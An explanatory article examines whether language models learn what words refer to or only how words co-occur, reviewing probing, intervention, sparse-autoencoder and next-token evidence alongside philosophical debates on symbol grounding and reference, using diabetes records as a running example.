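# Do language models learn what words refer to, or only how words co-occur? The evidence from probing, intervention and next-token tests

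## The question and the three kinds of test

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. If it learns only from text, it never encounters the things its words stand for. It can still produce a competent page about diabetes, and researchers disagree about what that page is evidence of. Some hold that the model has learned only patterns of word use. Others hold that predicting text this well requires some internal representation of what the text describes. An older puzzle, the symbol grounding problem, underlies the dispute. Quigley and Maynard (2026) state it in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* as the question of how a token such as "cat" can be about cats.

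In ordinary text, the word "diabetes" appears near "insulin", "blood sugar" and "diet". Health systems record and bill for diagnoses using codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose tenth revision uses E11 for type 2 diabetes. The code is narrower than the word, but each stands for a disorder in which blood sugar stays too high. That disorder is the referent, meaning the thing, kind or state of affairs in the world that a word or code stands for.

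A model trained on clinical notes or codes might learn which tokens tend to occur together. For example, E11, the code for type 2 diabetes, often precedes codes for kidney disease, and "metformin", the usual first drug for the disease, often follows the word "diabetes". These regularities are surface statistics, meaning patterns that one can describe without mentioning what the tokens stand for. A model might also learn to track the world state, which is the situation that a sequence describes or results from. For a medical record, that is the patient's condition. The record often doesn't match the condition. A person can have diabetes for years before anyone writes E11, and the code can stay in the file after later tests come back normal.

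A model could contain a number that rises and falls with each patient's blood sugar and still not connect the word "diabetes" to that number. Even if it does connect them, philosophers dispute whether the word then refers to the disease. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone cannot teach a model meaning.

Sceptics often say that a language model learns "only statistics". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a blunt version of this view, in which the model has counted how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a" and predicts the next word from those counts. But the phrase "only statistics" is ambiguous. Every trained network has learned statistics, since its training data offer nothing else to learn, and the disagreement is about what those statistics describe. Suppose a model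 has to estimate the probability that the next code in a patient's medical record will be one for diabetic eye disease. It could use how often that code has followed the last few codes, or it could estimate how long the patient has had high blood sugar and get the probability from that. Both methods are statistical and may give nearly the same number on common records, but only the second represents anything about the patient.

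The fact that a model was trained on next-token prediction does not show which route it takes. Beckmann and Queloz point to "grokking", in which a network spends a long time apparently just memorising its training examples, then abruptly switches to a compact solution that works on new ones, even though the training objective has not changed. They also concede to the sceptic that any model that predicts the output of a complex process well will use internal variables of some kind, and that efficient compression makes those variables line up with the real causes. So finding a number inside a model that tracks diabetes is roughly what one should expect, and does not yet show that the number is about diabetes.

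Researchers have tried to answer such questions by reading a model's internal states, by changing those states, and by checking which continuations the model rates as more probable. The first two methods require some idea of what the internal states represent.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A token is the unit that a model reads and writes. It can be a common word, part of a rarer one or, in a model for health records, a whole diagnosis code such as E11 (type 2 diabetes). In training, the model receives a sequence and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An optimisation procedure compares those probabilities with the token that followed and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token slightly more probable. The procedure repeats this across the whole training set, without anyone telling the model what E11 means.

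Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is the same for every occurrence of that token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the running vector:

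*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + (what attention adds) + (what the feed-forward network adds)

A hidden state is the vector *h*ₗ at a given layer *l* and a given position. Before the first layer, the vector for "discharge" is the same whether a nurse is describing a wound or a patient going home. A few layers later, the model has changed it based on the surrounding words. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

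Much research on hidden states assumes that a model encodes a property as a direction, so the further a hidden state lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, treats this assumption as an approximation that works in some settings and has known counterexamples in others. The assumption appeals to researchers because directions are easy to find and manipulate.

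### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states, while the language model itself stays frozen. Suppose a team has 10,000 clinical notes, each from a patient with a blood test on file. They run the model over every note, save the hidden state *h* at the last token from some chosen layer, and fit a linear probe:

*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

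The team fits the weights *W* and the offset *b* to make the prediction *ŷ* match the blood tests. The function *g* turns raw scores into probabilities for a category such as "diabetic" and leaves the score unchanged for a number such as blood sugar. The team then tests the probe on notes that were not used to fit it. If its predictions are accurate, the hidden states contain the property in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

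*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which nobody can call high or low without something to compare it with. A more basic limit is that the model computes its hidden states from the note, so they cannot hold more information about the patient than the note does. A probe can therefore show at most that the model has rearranged this information so that a simple readout can find it. A high score doesn't prove even that, because the probe may have learned the task by itself or the input may already reveal the answer. The model may also hold the information without using it.

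A probe can score well by learning the task itself. If a hidden state preserves the identity of the current word, a probe for parts of speech can do this by memorizing which label goes with each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that links the vector for "walk" to the label "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much of this happens. They trained probes on hidden states from ELMo, a pre-transformer language model, to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in an annotated corpus. They then repeated the procedure on a control task, in which they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. ELMo cannot have encoded these random tags,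 so a probe can succeed on the control task only by memorising which word got which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

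The three probes are about equally accurate on real tags. But the large nonlinear probe also gets 92.8 percent on meaningless labels, so its 97.3 percent on real tags is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make word identity easier to read.

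Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in real tagging but always has the same tag in the control task, which makes the control trivial and unlike language. They also recommend the most powerful probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information a hidden state contains. That probe is right for measuring information but wrong for finding out what a model has worked out, since a hidden state that preserves its input contains whatever the input contained. Belinkov raises a more practical difficulty. Giving each word a random tag suits tests of single-word properties, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for a whole sentence.

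One answer is to design the control around the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A probe for type 2 diabetes would need a similar control for age.

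**Inputs that give the answer away.** A probe can pass every control task and still report nothing beyond what is written in the note. If the note mentions metformin, a program that only counts words will flag the patient as diabetic, with no neural network involved. The remedy is to run that program and record how well it does. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this into a general scale. The floor is the score that a declared set of simple inputs can reach. The ceiling is the best score that anything could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's score is informative only in so far as it rises into that gap:

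*U* = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg mostly works with *R*², the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for. If *T* is the target and *O* is the simple inputs, the floor is 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*), which is one minus the fraction of the variation that remains once *O* is fixed. The ceiling is the same expression with the full input in place of *O*.

Suppose a probe predicts patients' average blood sugar from hidden states with an *R*² of 0.60. At one hospital, the list of prescribed drugs alone reaches 0.50 (the floor) and the best possible prediction from the whole record reaches 0.75 (the ceiling), so *U* = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40. At a second hospital, the notes rarely mention drugs and the floor is 0.10. With the same ceiling, *U* = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77. The probe's *R*² is the same at both hospitals, but at the second it covers nearly twice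 the share of the gap between floor and ceiling. At a third hospital, doctors type the blood sugar reading into most notes and the floor is 0.74. The gap is then only 0.01, so no probe score could show much, and a rounding error in either the floor or the ceiling would change *U* greatly.

The same reasoning can show that a drop in a probe's score doesn't reflect a worse representation. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated studies, where both reference points can be derived mathematically. When the studies became noisier, the probe's *R*² dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, and *U* rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The data had become less informative, but the hidden states kept at least as large a share of the information that remained.

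Garg also computed floors for well-known probes on language models. One set of probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat with 0.94 to 0.98 accuracy. The floor, set by a classifier that saw only short runs of text from the same conversations, was 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays meant to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the probe scores whether the model represents them. Probes for whether a statement is true beat their floor by much more. After training on comparisons between numbers, they scored 0.97 on a set of Spanish–English translations, where the floor was 0.49, about chance.

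The floor depends on which simple inputs the researcher chooses. Weak inputs lower the floor and inflate *U*, so Garg recommends fixing the inputs before looking at any probe score, or reporting several floors of increasing strength. The ceiling is harder to determine, and Garg had no way to estimate it for natural text. Garg therefore set it to 1, which can only make *U* smaller.

**Probes can find information that a model does not use.** In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the models find the right answer. Probes still recovered tense from these models. For one architecture they scored 82.8 percent, compared with 82.9 percent for a model trained on mixed tenses, where guessing would score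 50 percent. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with. When models trained on the ordinary data started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to between 60 and 63 percent.

A better probe cannot fix this, because a probe takes only the hidden state as input and does not test how the rest of the model uses it.

### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to a hidden state, made to see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The most common kind adds a direction:

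*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *v* is the direction and α sets how far to move along it. The direction can be the weight vector of a trained probe or a difference of averages, such as the mean hidden state over notes on diabetic patients minus the mean over notes on everyone else. The experimenter replaces *h* with *h*′ and runs the remaining layers.

If *v* encodes diabetes and the model uses it, doing this to a note about a broken wrist should make the continuation mention blood sugar checks and slow healing more than before, but not asthma. An intervention provides stronger evidence when it confirms a more specific prediction. An increase in the word "diabetes" alone would be much weaker evidence, because a direction that only promotes the word would have the same effect.

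Researchers can also remove a direction from a hidden state *h*. If *w* is the probe's weight vector, then *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w* is the hidden state without its component along *w*. Experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Belinkov reports that adjusting hidden states with the help of a probe improved a model's grasp of subject–verb agreement in one experiment, but that in another, removing properties that probes had read easily did not necessarily do much damage to the model's predictions. Such a null result is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere or reach the same answer another way, and the removal may be incomplete or disturb other properties.

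Interventions also help show whether a probe expresses the tester's interpretation or the model's. The tester chose the label "diabetic", gathered the examples and fitted *W*. Quigley and Maynard hold that a readout the tester supplies is part of the measuring instrument, and that evidence that the system itself implements the interpretation must come from the system's own mechanisms. An intervention provides at least this kind of evidence, because it changes *h* and tests how the model's own later layers respond.

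Probes and interventions of this sort start from a property that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts from the hidden states alone. It is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a few active components, called features, from a very large learned set. An encoder turns *h* into a long list *z* that consists almost entirely of zeros. A decoder *D* then rebuilds *h* by adding up the directions that belong to the non-zero entries. In the standard version, training minimises

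‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises having much active at once, and λ sets the balance. The idea rests on a hypothesis called superposition: models may pack far more features into a hidden state than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. If so, single neurons will look like jumbles, and something has to pull the directions apart.

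In the best-known result, which Beckmann and Queloz retell, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. The feature reached its highest values only when the bridge was present in the input. The researchers then set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, and when asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Together, the feature's sensitivity, specificity and causal effect are much stronger evidence that it represents the bridge than a probe score would be.

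The tool has faults that matter for a term like "diabetes". Barez and colleagues describe features that fail to fire where they should. For example, a feature for words that start with S may miss "short" because a more specific feature fires instead. They also report that retraining an autoencoder on the same data from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features. Failing to find a diabetes feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks one. A person or program names each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it fires most.

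### Next-token tests

In a next-token test, the tester gives the model a sequence and checks whether its top prediction is a valid continuation. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it works only where firm rules limit what can come next. For example, the next move in a game has to be legal, and a man's hospital record should not continue with the code for diabetes in pregnancy.

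Valid predictions are weak evidence of how a model arrived at them. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program that stores every possible sequence of tic-tac-toe moves in a table. It would predict the next board perfectly, but it would be unhelpful to credit it with a model of the game. They therefore define a world model by what happens inside a network and leave the accuracy of its predictions out of the definition.

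### When a network has a world model

Their definition starts with a world *W* and a process of observation that turns it into data *X*. For health records, *W* is the patients themselves, and observation includes every step from the blood test to a clerk entering the code. The network's earlier layers turn *X* into hidden states *Z*, and its later layers turn *Z* into outputs *Y*. A candidate world model *M* is a simplified version of *W*, such as which patients have diabetes.

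We can get *M* in two ways. In the first, a doctor examines the patient directly and gives a diagnosis. In the second, someone writes the patient's record, the network's early layers process it, and a simple function such as a linear probe reads the hidden state. The hidden states contain the world model if both ways give the same result, at least to a good approximation. Both must use only functions from a simple class fixed beforehand. Without that restriction, the definition would be empty, because one could pick any function of the hidden states and call its output a model of something.

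Li and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to classify the reviews as positive or negative as well as the best systems of the day. Here *M* is the reviewer's sentiment, and the direct route is a human reader's judgement. The readout is very simple because it is the value of one neuron.

Matching routes are not enough, because the match can be trivial. The world model must also be *learned*, which for Li and colleagues means that no equally simple function can extract it directly from the data *X*. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of relations such as country and capital, so a linear probe that finds geography in a network may have found something that was already in the data. In the medical case, if E11 is one of the codes, a weighted sum over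 the codes in a record will pick out most patients with diabetes. A probe that does the same from hidden states is therefore not evidence that the network learned a world model, however high it scores. A much better test uses patients who have diabetes but no code for it yet.

The condition resembles Garg's floor, but Garg applies strong predictors to a limited part of the input, while Li and colleagues apply a weak predictor to all of it. A representation could meet one standard and fail the other, because a linear function of the full record might miss a pattern that a nonlinear predictor finds in the drug list alone. Li and colleagues also mention a fallback for when *X* and *Z* differ greatly in size: pass the data through a random function and see whether the readout works just as well on the result.

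A world model must also be *emergent*, meaning that no simple function of the output should yield it. Finding sentiment inside a network trained to label sentiment is no surprise. Similarly, a model trained on diagnosis codes gives E11 a probability at every step, so a probe for "E11 comes next" only recovers what the model was about to output. Blood sugar is a more interesting target because the model never has to output it.

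To be *causal*, a world model must predict some aspect of what the network does. When the researchers who found the sentiment neuron fixed it at zero, the continuations were negative, and when they fixed it at one, the continuations were positive. The neuron determined only the tone, not the next character, but that is enough to count as causal. A world model that determined the entire output would be *causally complete*, which Li and colleagues think is unlikely in a system as large as ChatGPT. They also allow for a *local* world model, which holds in only some situations, and they suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local ones. A network may even satisfy the definition only approximately and use crude rules of thumb the rest of the time.

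None of these conditions is about reference, and Li and colleagues prefer not to ask whether a network "understands" anything. In the diabetes case, the state *M* is named after the doctor's diagnosis, which the experimenter supplied. Quigley and Maynard make the same point about their own audit, where agreement with a declared standard may show only that the system conforms to an analyst's assignment of meanings. This leaves open whether the assignment captures the system's own content. So even if a network had a learned, emergent and causal model of blood sugar, one could still doubt that its token "diabetes" refers to the disease.

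## Arguments over whether text alone can fix what a word refers to

Whether a model's token "diabetes" could refer to the disease depends on what makes any word refer to anything. Some philosophers think reference depends on the speaker's ability to recognise and handle the thing, others on the word's history, others on what an internal state was selected to do, and others on the speaker's mind. They reach different conclusions about the same model and disagree about whether an experiment could change those conclusions.

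### The dictionary and the octopus

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) is about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. The rules apply to a symbol's shape, so a program can manipulate the word "horse" correctly even though nothing in the program connects the word to horses. The person reading the output supplies the meaning. Harnad asked how the meaning could belong to the program itself.

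His example is someone who has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and nothing else. Each entry explains one unknown string with other unknown strings. As a second language this might just be possible, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts, but they could draw on a first language and on experience of the world. Harnad thinks that nobody could learn a *first* language this way. The argument is roughly:

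1. The learner has access only to symbols and to their relations with other symbols.
2. Such relations can pass a connection to the world from one symbol to another, but they cannot create one.
3. None of the learner's symbols has such a connection to begin with.
4. So none of them ever gets one.

Defenders of symbolic programs replied that one only has to connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. In his own proposal, a system first forms internal copies of what horses look like, then learns which features distinguish horses from everything it might confuse with them, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. It can then learn other words from definitions, such as "foal" from "young horse".

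In 1990, Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he even suggested them as the mechanism for learning categories from sensory input. A language model is a neural network without the sensory input. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, Harnad argued that such a model can still only define words by other words. A correspondent had suggested that language models are grounded indirectly, through the experience of the people who wrote the text, much as blind people learn about colour from the sighted. Harnad agreed that most words are grounded indirectly. He and his colleagues had found that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But unlike blind people, who have many words grounded in their own experience, a text-only model has no directly grounded words.

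Bender and Koller make a similar argument about language models with a story. Two people stranded on neighbouring islands message each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never seen a coconut, and however well it uses the signal for "coconut", it seems not to know what the word means.

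Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a language model trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning", because its training data contain only one side of that relation.

The octopus story originally included a prediction that the octopus could not give a useful answer if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that current models often answer such questions plausibly, so they retell the story with an octopus that the islanders might never detect. Many readers will still feel that its signals mean nothing, but this version makes no prediction about behaviour, so no next-token test could count against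 it.

The premise most open to attack is that form alone reveals nothing about the things words refer to. People write "Paris" near "Seine" because the river runs through the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that speakers tend to recount events in the order they happened and to put words for related things close together. Text therefore carries a good deal of information about the world.

The patterns in a text don't necessarily fix what its words refer to. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before either planet discovers chemistry, people on both could write the same sentences about "water". Two models trained on those sentences, one on each planet, would be identical, even though "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

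Externalists hold that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker, so they agree with Bender and Koller that patterns in text are not enough to fix what a word refers to. But in Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, people on two planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water", and the word refers to a different substance on each planet. If beliefs don't settle what these people's words refer to either, a model's lack of beliefs may not matter to whether its words refer.

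### Words with histories

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, develop this reply with two examples. In the first, a logic student called Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". This is the only sentence Luke has ever read about Peano, and it is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In the second, ants at a picnic happen to trace the same letters in the sand. They ask whether a language model's output is more like Luke's message or the ants' trail.

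1. Luke's message says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano.
2. Luke knows nothing of substance about Peano and could not tell him from Gödel. His one belief about "Peano" describes Gödel.
3. So a speaker can refer to someone without knowledge or experience of them.
4. Luke's message differs from the ants' trail because his use of the name traces back, through other people's uses, to Peano himself.
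5. The text that language models train on has histories of this kind too.

Mandelkern and Linzen conclude only that a model's isolation from the world is no reason to deny that its words refer. This leaves open whether the model continues the chain of use that links a word to its referent or just reproduces the word's form. They note that chatbots use language in apparently ordinary ways, but treat this as only a first indication that models continue the chain.

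They also use Putnam's case of speakers who cannot tell an elm from a beech. If such a speaker points at an elm and calls it a beech, we take the statement to be false, so "beech" must still refer to beeches. Putnam explains this partly by saying that ordinary speakers defer to people who know trees.

In another thought experiment, Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to use it competently. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that when Izzy writes "Peano", he refers to Peano. Harnad would have to deny this if Izzy really has no directly grounded words. But someone who doubts that language models refer can still accept that Izzy does, because he is a person and presumably means something by what he writes.

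That is a serious gap in the analogy. Saul Kripke, who developed the historical account of names, held that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for, an intention that ants lack. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the demand that speakers intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, because Luke would then refer to Gödel. They find it more plausible that a speaker needs some implicit intention to follow the community's usage, such as a small child might have, and leave open whether a model could have one.

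In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Koch argues that reference doesn't require any intention that a model would be unable to form. He assumes that models have no mental states, at least not in our sense, which makes his position harder to defend. He is concerned with semantic reference (what a word refers to), not speaker's reference (what someone means to pick out by using it). On his account, a model can inherit the reference of a name from its training data, provided that training preserves reference. Koch extends the claim from names to a broad class of "paradigm terms", including words for natural and social kinds, and "diabetes" looks like a candidate.

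Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy for attributing meaning to model output needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, the philosopher of speech acts. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication, but argues that its sentences can still be true or false.

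### Water and oxygen

Even if a model does continue the chain linking a word to its referent, the word's history involves more than that referent. In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag asks why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. The word's history explains why it doesn't refer to XYZ, which no one on Earth has ever encountered. But oxygen was also present every time someone on Earth pointed at water and named it, so the word's history leads back to both H₂O and oxygen.

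Ostertag relies here on a contrastive account of explanation: to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a difference between them. If John developed paresis and two acquaintances did not, his untreated syphilis explains the difference because neither of them had it. The presence of H₂O in the history of the word "water" does not explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because oxygen is in that history too.

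Deference to experts could make "water" refer only to pure H₂O if ordinary speakers deferred to the right subset of expert uses, since even chemists often use the word loosely. A chemist who asks for a glass of water will accept an impure sample, and one who asks for more warm water for a bath around a reaction means something looser than one running an experiment sensitive to isotopes. Ostertag doubts that one can explain how speakers defer to only the right uses without bringing back the beliefs and abilities that the appeal to history was meant to replace.

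The word "diabetes" raises the same problem. Nearly every time a doctor used it for a patient's condition, the patient had the disease and also had high blood sugar, either then or earlier. Why does the word refer to the disease and not to the high blood sugar?

This is a good objection to the claim that history alone fixes reference, but it applies to people's words as much as to a model's. When Luke says "water", he does refer to water and not oxygen, so something besides history must help fix the reference. If experts settle it once for the whole community, a model might inherit the result just as Luke does, but if every speaker has to contribute an intention, the model needs one too. Ostertag accepts that models' outputs could in principle refer if models can have referential intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other people's usage, but he doubts that either condition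 holds.

### Do words refer, or only people?

In *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), Baggio and Murphy disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen's starting point. Baggio and Murphy are internalists, who explain what words mean through the speaker's mind rather than through links between words and things.

Part of their complaint is that the historical account doesn't cover every kind of word. It suits names and words for natural kinds, but "democracy" and "love" don't trace back to an object that somebody once pointed at. "Here" refers to wherever the speaker is, and it isn't clear that a language model has a location. An externalist can accept all this and still keep the argument for names and natural kinds. Disease terms are then hard to classify, because an illness such as diabetes occurs naturally but committees set the blood sugar threshold for diagnosing it.

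More fundamentally, Baggio and Murphy dispute that words refer at all. They follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1950 that referring is something people do with words. The ants' trail and Luke's text give a reader the same marks. In their view, the two seem different because the reader assumes that Luke intended to communicate something and interprets his message accordingly. They argue that language models cannot form such intentions, so neither the models nor their words refer.

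They also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They consider it obvious that its output would have no philosophical significance, even if the model were as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. But Mandelkern and Linzen could agree that the model's words would not refer, since the trails have no history of use. The case is therefore compatible with externalism, and arguably illustrates it.

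Baggio and Murphy recognise a problem with their position. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to nobody, it is hard to call any statement in the biography true or false, and people have practical reasons to check such statements. They suggest saying that the text is still *about* Peano, because the same sentences would be about him if a person had written them. A doctor could then call a model's summary of a patient wrong without claiming that the model refers to the patient.

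### States selected for a job

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about a model's internal states rather than words. Their "vector grounding problem" is how a vector could be about something in the world without a human interpreter. They distinguish five things that researchers have meant by "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "dog" to |
| --- | --- |
| Referential | Dogs |
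| Sensorimotor | A sensory representation, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The sense that two speakers settle on in conversation |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs, for example in a database |

Only referential grounding links a representation to the world. The other kinds of grounding link it to further representations, whose own connection to the world then needs explaining. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue against Harnad that a robot's internal image of a horse also needs something that makes it an image *of a horse*. Harnad can reply that he never treated images as sufficient. He wrote in 1990 that an internal copy of a horse does not mean the horse, any more than a camera image does, and he ties grounding to the ability to recognise and manipulate things.

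Coelho Mollo and Millière base their account of referential grounding on theories of representation in animals. Their account requires an internal state to meet two conditions.

**It must carry information about the thing.** Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. The causal route can be long: most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. A language model depends on people's reports for everything, but Coelho Mollo and Millière see no reason why reports should be enough for uranium but not for dogs.

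To represent something, a state must have the function of carrying information about it. Functions come from a history of selection. Hearts make noise as well as pump blood, but pumping is their function because it is why hearts persist. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because detecting edges helped earlier animals. They can also respond in error, as they do to the edges of an illusory triangle. Without a function, a state could correlate with something but could not be wrong about it, and so would not represent it.

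Selection might also help answer Ostertag's question, since an organism could have a state because it tracked water and not because it tracked oxygen. Water and oxygen are easy to separate, but if high blood sugar and diabetes almost always occur together in the training data, training may not favour a state that tracks one over a state that tracks the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière think traditional worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That is reasonable for many purposes, but anyone testing whether a model has learned a particular medical term will need to determine which of the possible contents its state has.

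The harder problem is that pre-training rewards a language model for predicting text, which seems to give its states functions that concern only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two answers. The simpler one appeals to later training, in which developers adjust the model to produce answers people prefer. If people prefer accurate answers, this training favours states that help the model get facts right, so its success depends on what the world is like.

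The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd for a procedure as minor as training on human ratings to make the difference between meaning and its absence, when pre-training produces most of what is impressive about these models. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output doesn't settle whether a system's states have meaning, since many simple animals have states with meaning and a complex system could produce impressive output without any. This answers Grindrod, but another difficulty remains. Raters reward what they *believe* to be accurate, so training will favour a state that tracks any mistake they share.

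Their other, more tentative answer is that pre-training alone may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that tracks the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. Training may then favour an internal state *because* it tracks something outside the text. Their main evidence is a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. They expect the effect only in limited domains where the text gives the right kind of signal.

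On this account, what a network represents depends on its history. Suppose a randomly initialised network happened to have exactly the same parameters as a trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the random network would represent nothing, even though the two would give the same output for every input, because no selection process gave its states a function. A short period of further training could begin to give its states a function.

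They also deny that cameras or a robot body would settle the matter. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, connects representations of words to representations of pictures. But its training rewards correct matches, and they doubt that this gives its states functions beyond matching.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a 2026 blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account may well imply that some of those states have meaning, in a very thin sense. This implication is easier to accept because they do not claim that a system with meaningful states understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) criticises the account for claiming so little, and asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence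 of understanding. One answer is that it lets a model's state be wrong about the world, whether or not anyone interprets it.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that language can only produce concepts about grounding, so another description of the grounding relation does not ground anything. This seems to confuse a theory with its subject. A description of grounding can be true without grounding anything, just as a description of digestion can be true without digesting anything.

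In the same blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models have content that does not match human concepts. A model might have a state that tracks "patients whom doctors write about as diabetic". Such a state would refer to something in the world, but not to what the word "diabetes" refers to.

### Profiles of use

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that both the historical and the function-based accounts make reference look too much like a single line from a word to a thing. We cannot inspect that line in other people. We judge that someone is referring to Paris by their ability to tell it apart from Paris, Texas, return to it later in the conversation, accept corrections and draw suitable inferences. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and dispositions a referential profile. In humans, it also involves perception, memory and feeling.

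A language model has no such experience, but Rhee thinks it can acquire a derivative profile. People's experience of Paris shapes how they write about it, and training turns the recurring patterns in that writing into numerical relations inside the model. The prompt "The Louvre is in" then calls up a different part of the profile from "The capital of France is".

An obvious objection is that Rhee's proposal is only relational grounding on a large scale. Models trained on Earth and on Twin Earth would have the same profile for "water", so the profile cannot make the word refer to H₂O. Rhee accepts that relations between words are not enough and that the grounding comes from human practice. The proposal is therefore best read as adding to externalism an account of how a model can use a word appropriately, while the word's history still explains what it refers to.

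### Relating words and applying them

What a word refers to is a separate question from what a speaker can do with it. In *Lexical Competence* (1997), the philosopher Diego Marconi divided the ability to use a word into two parts. *Inferential competence* is knowing how words relate, for example that a beech is a tree and that trees have roots. *Referential competence* is being able to apply words to things, for example by picking out the beech in a park or naming it when someone points to it. A person can lose one without the other. Some people with brain damage can define a word but cannot name the object in front of them, and others have the reverse problem.

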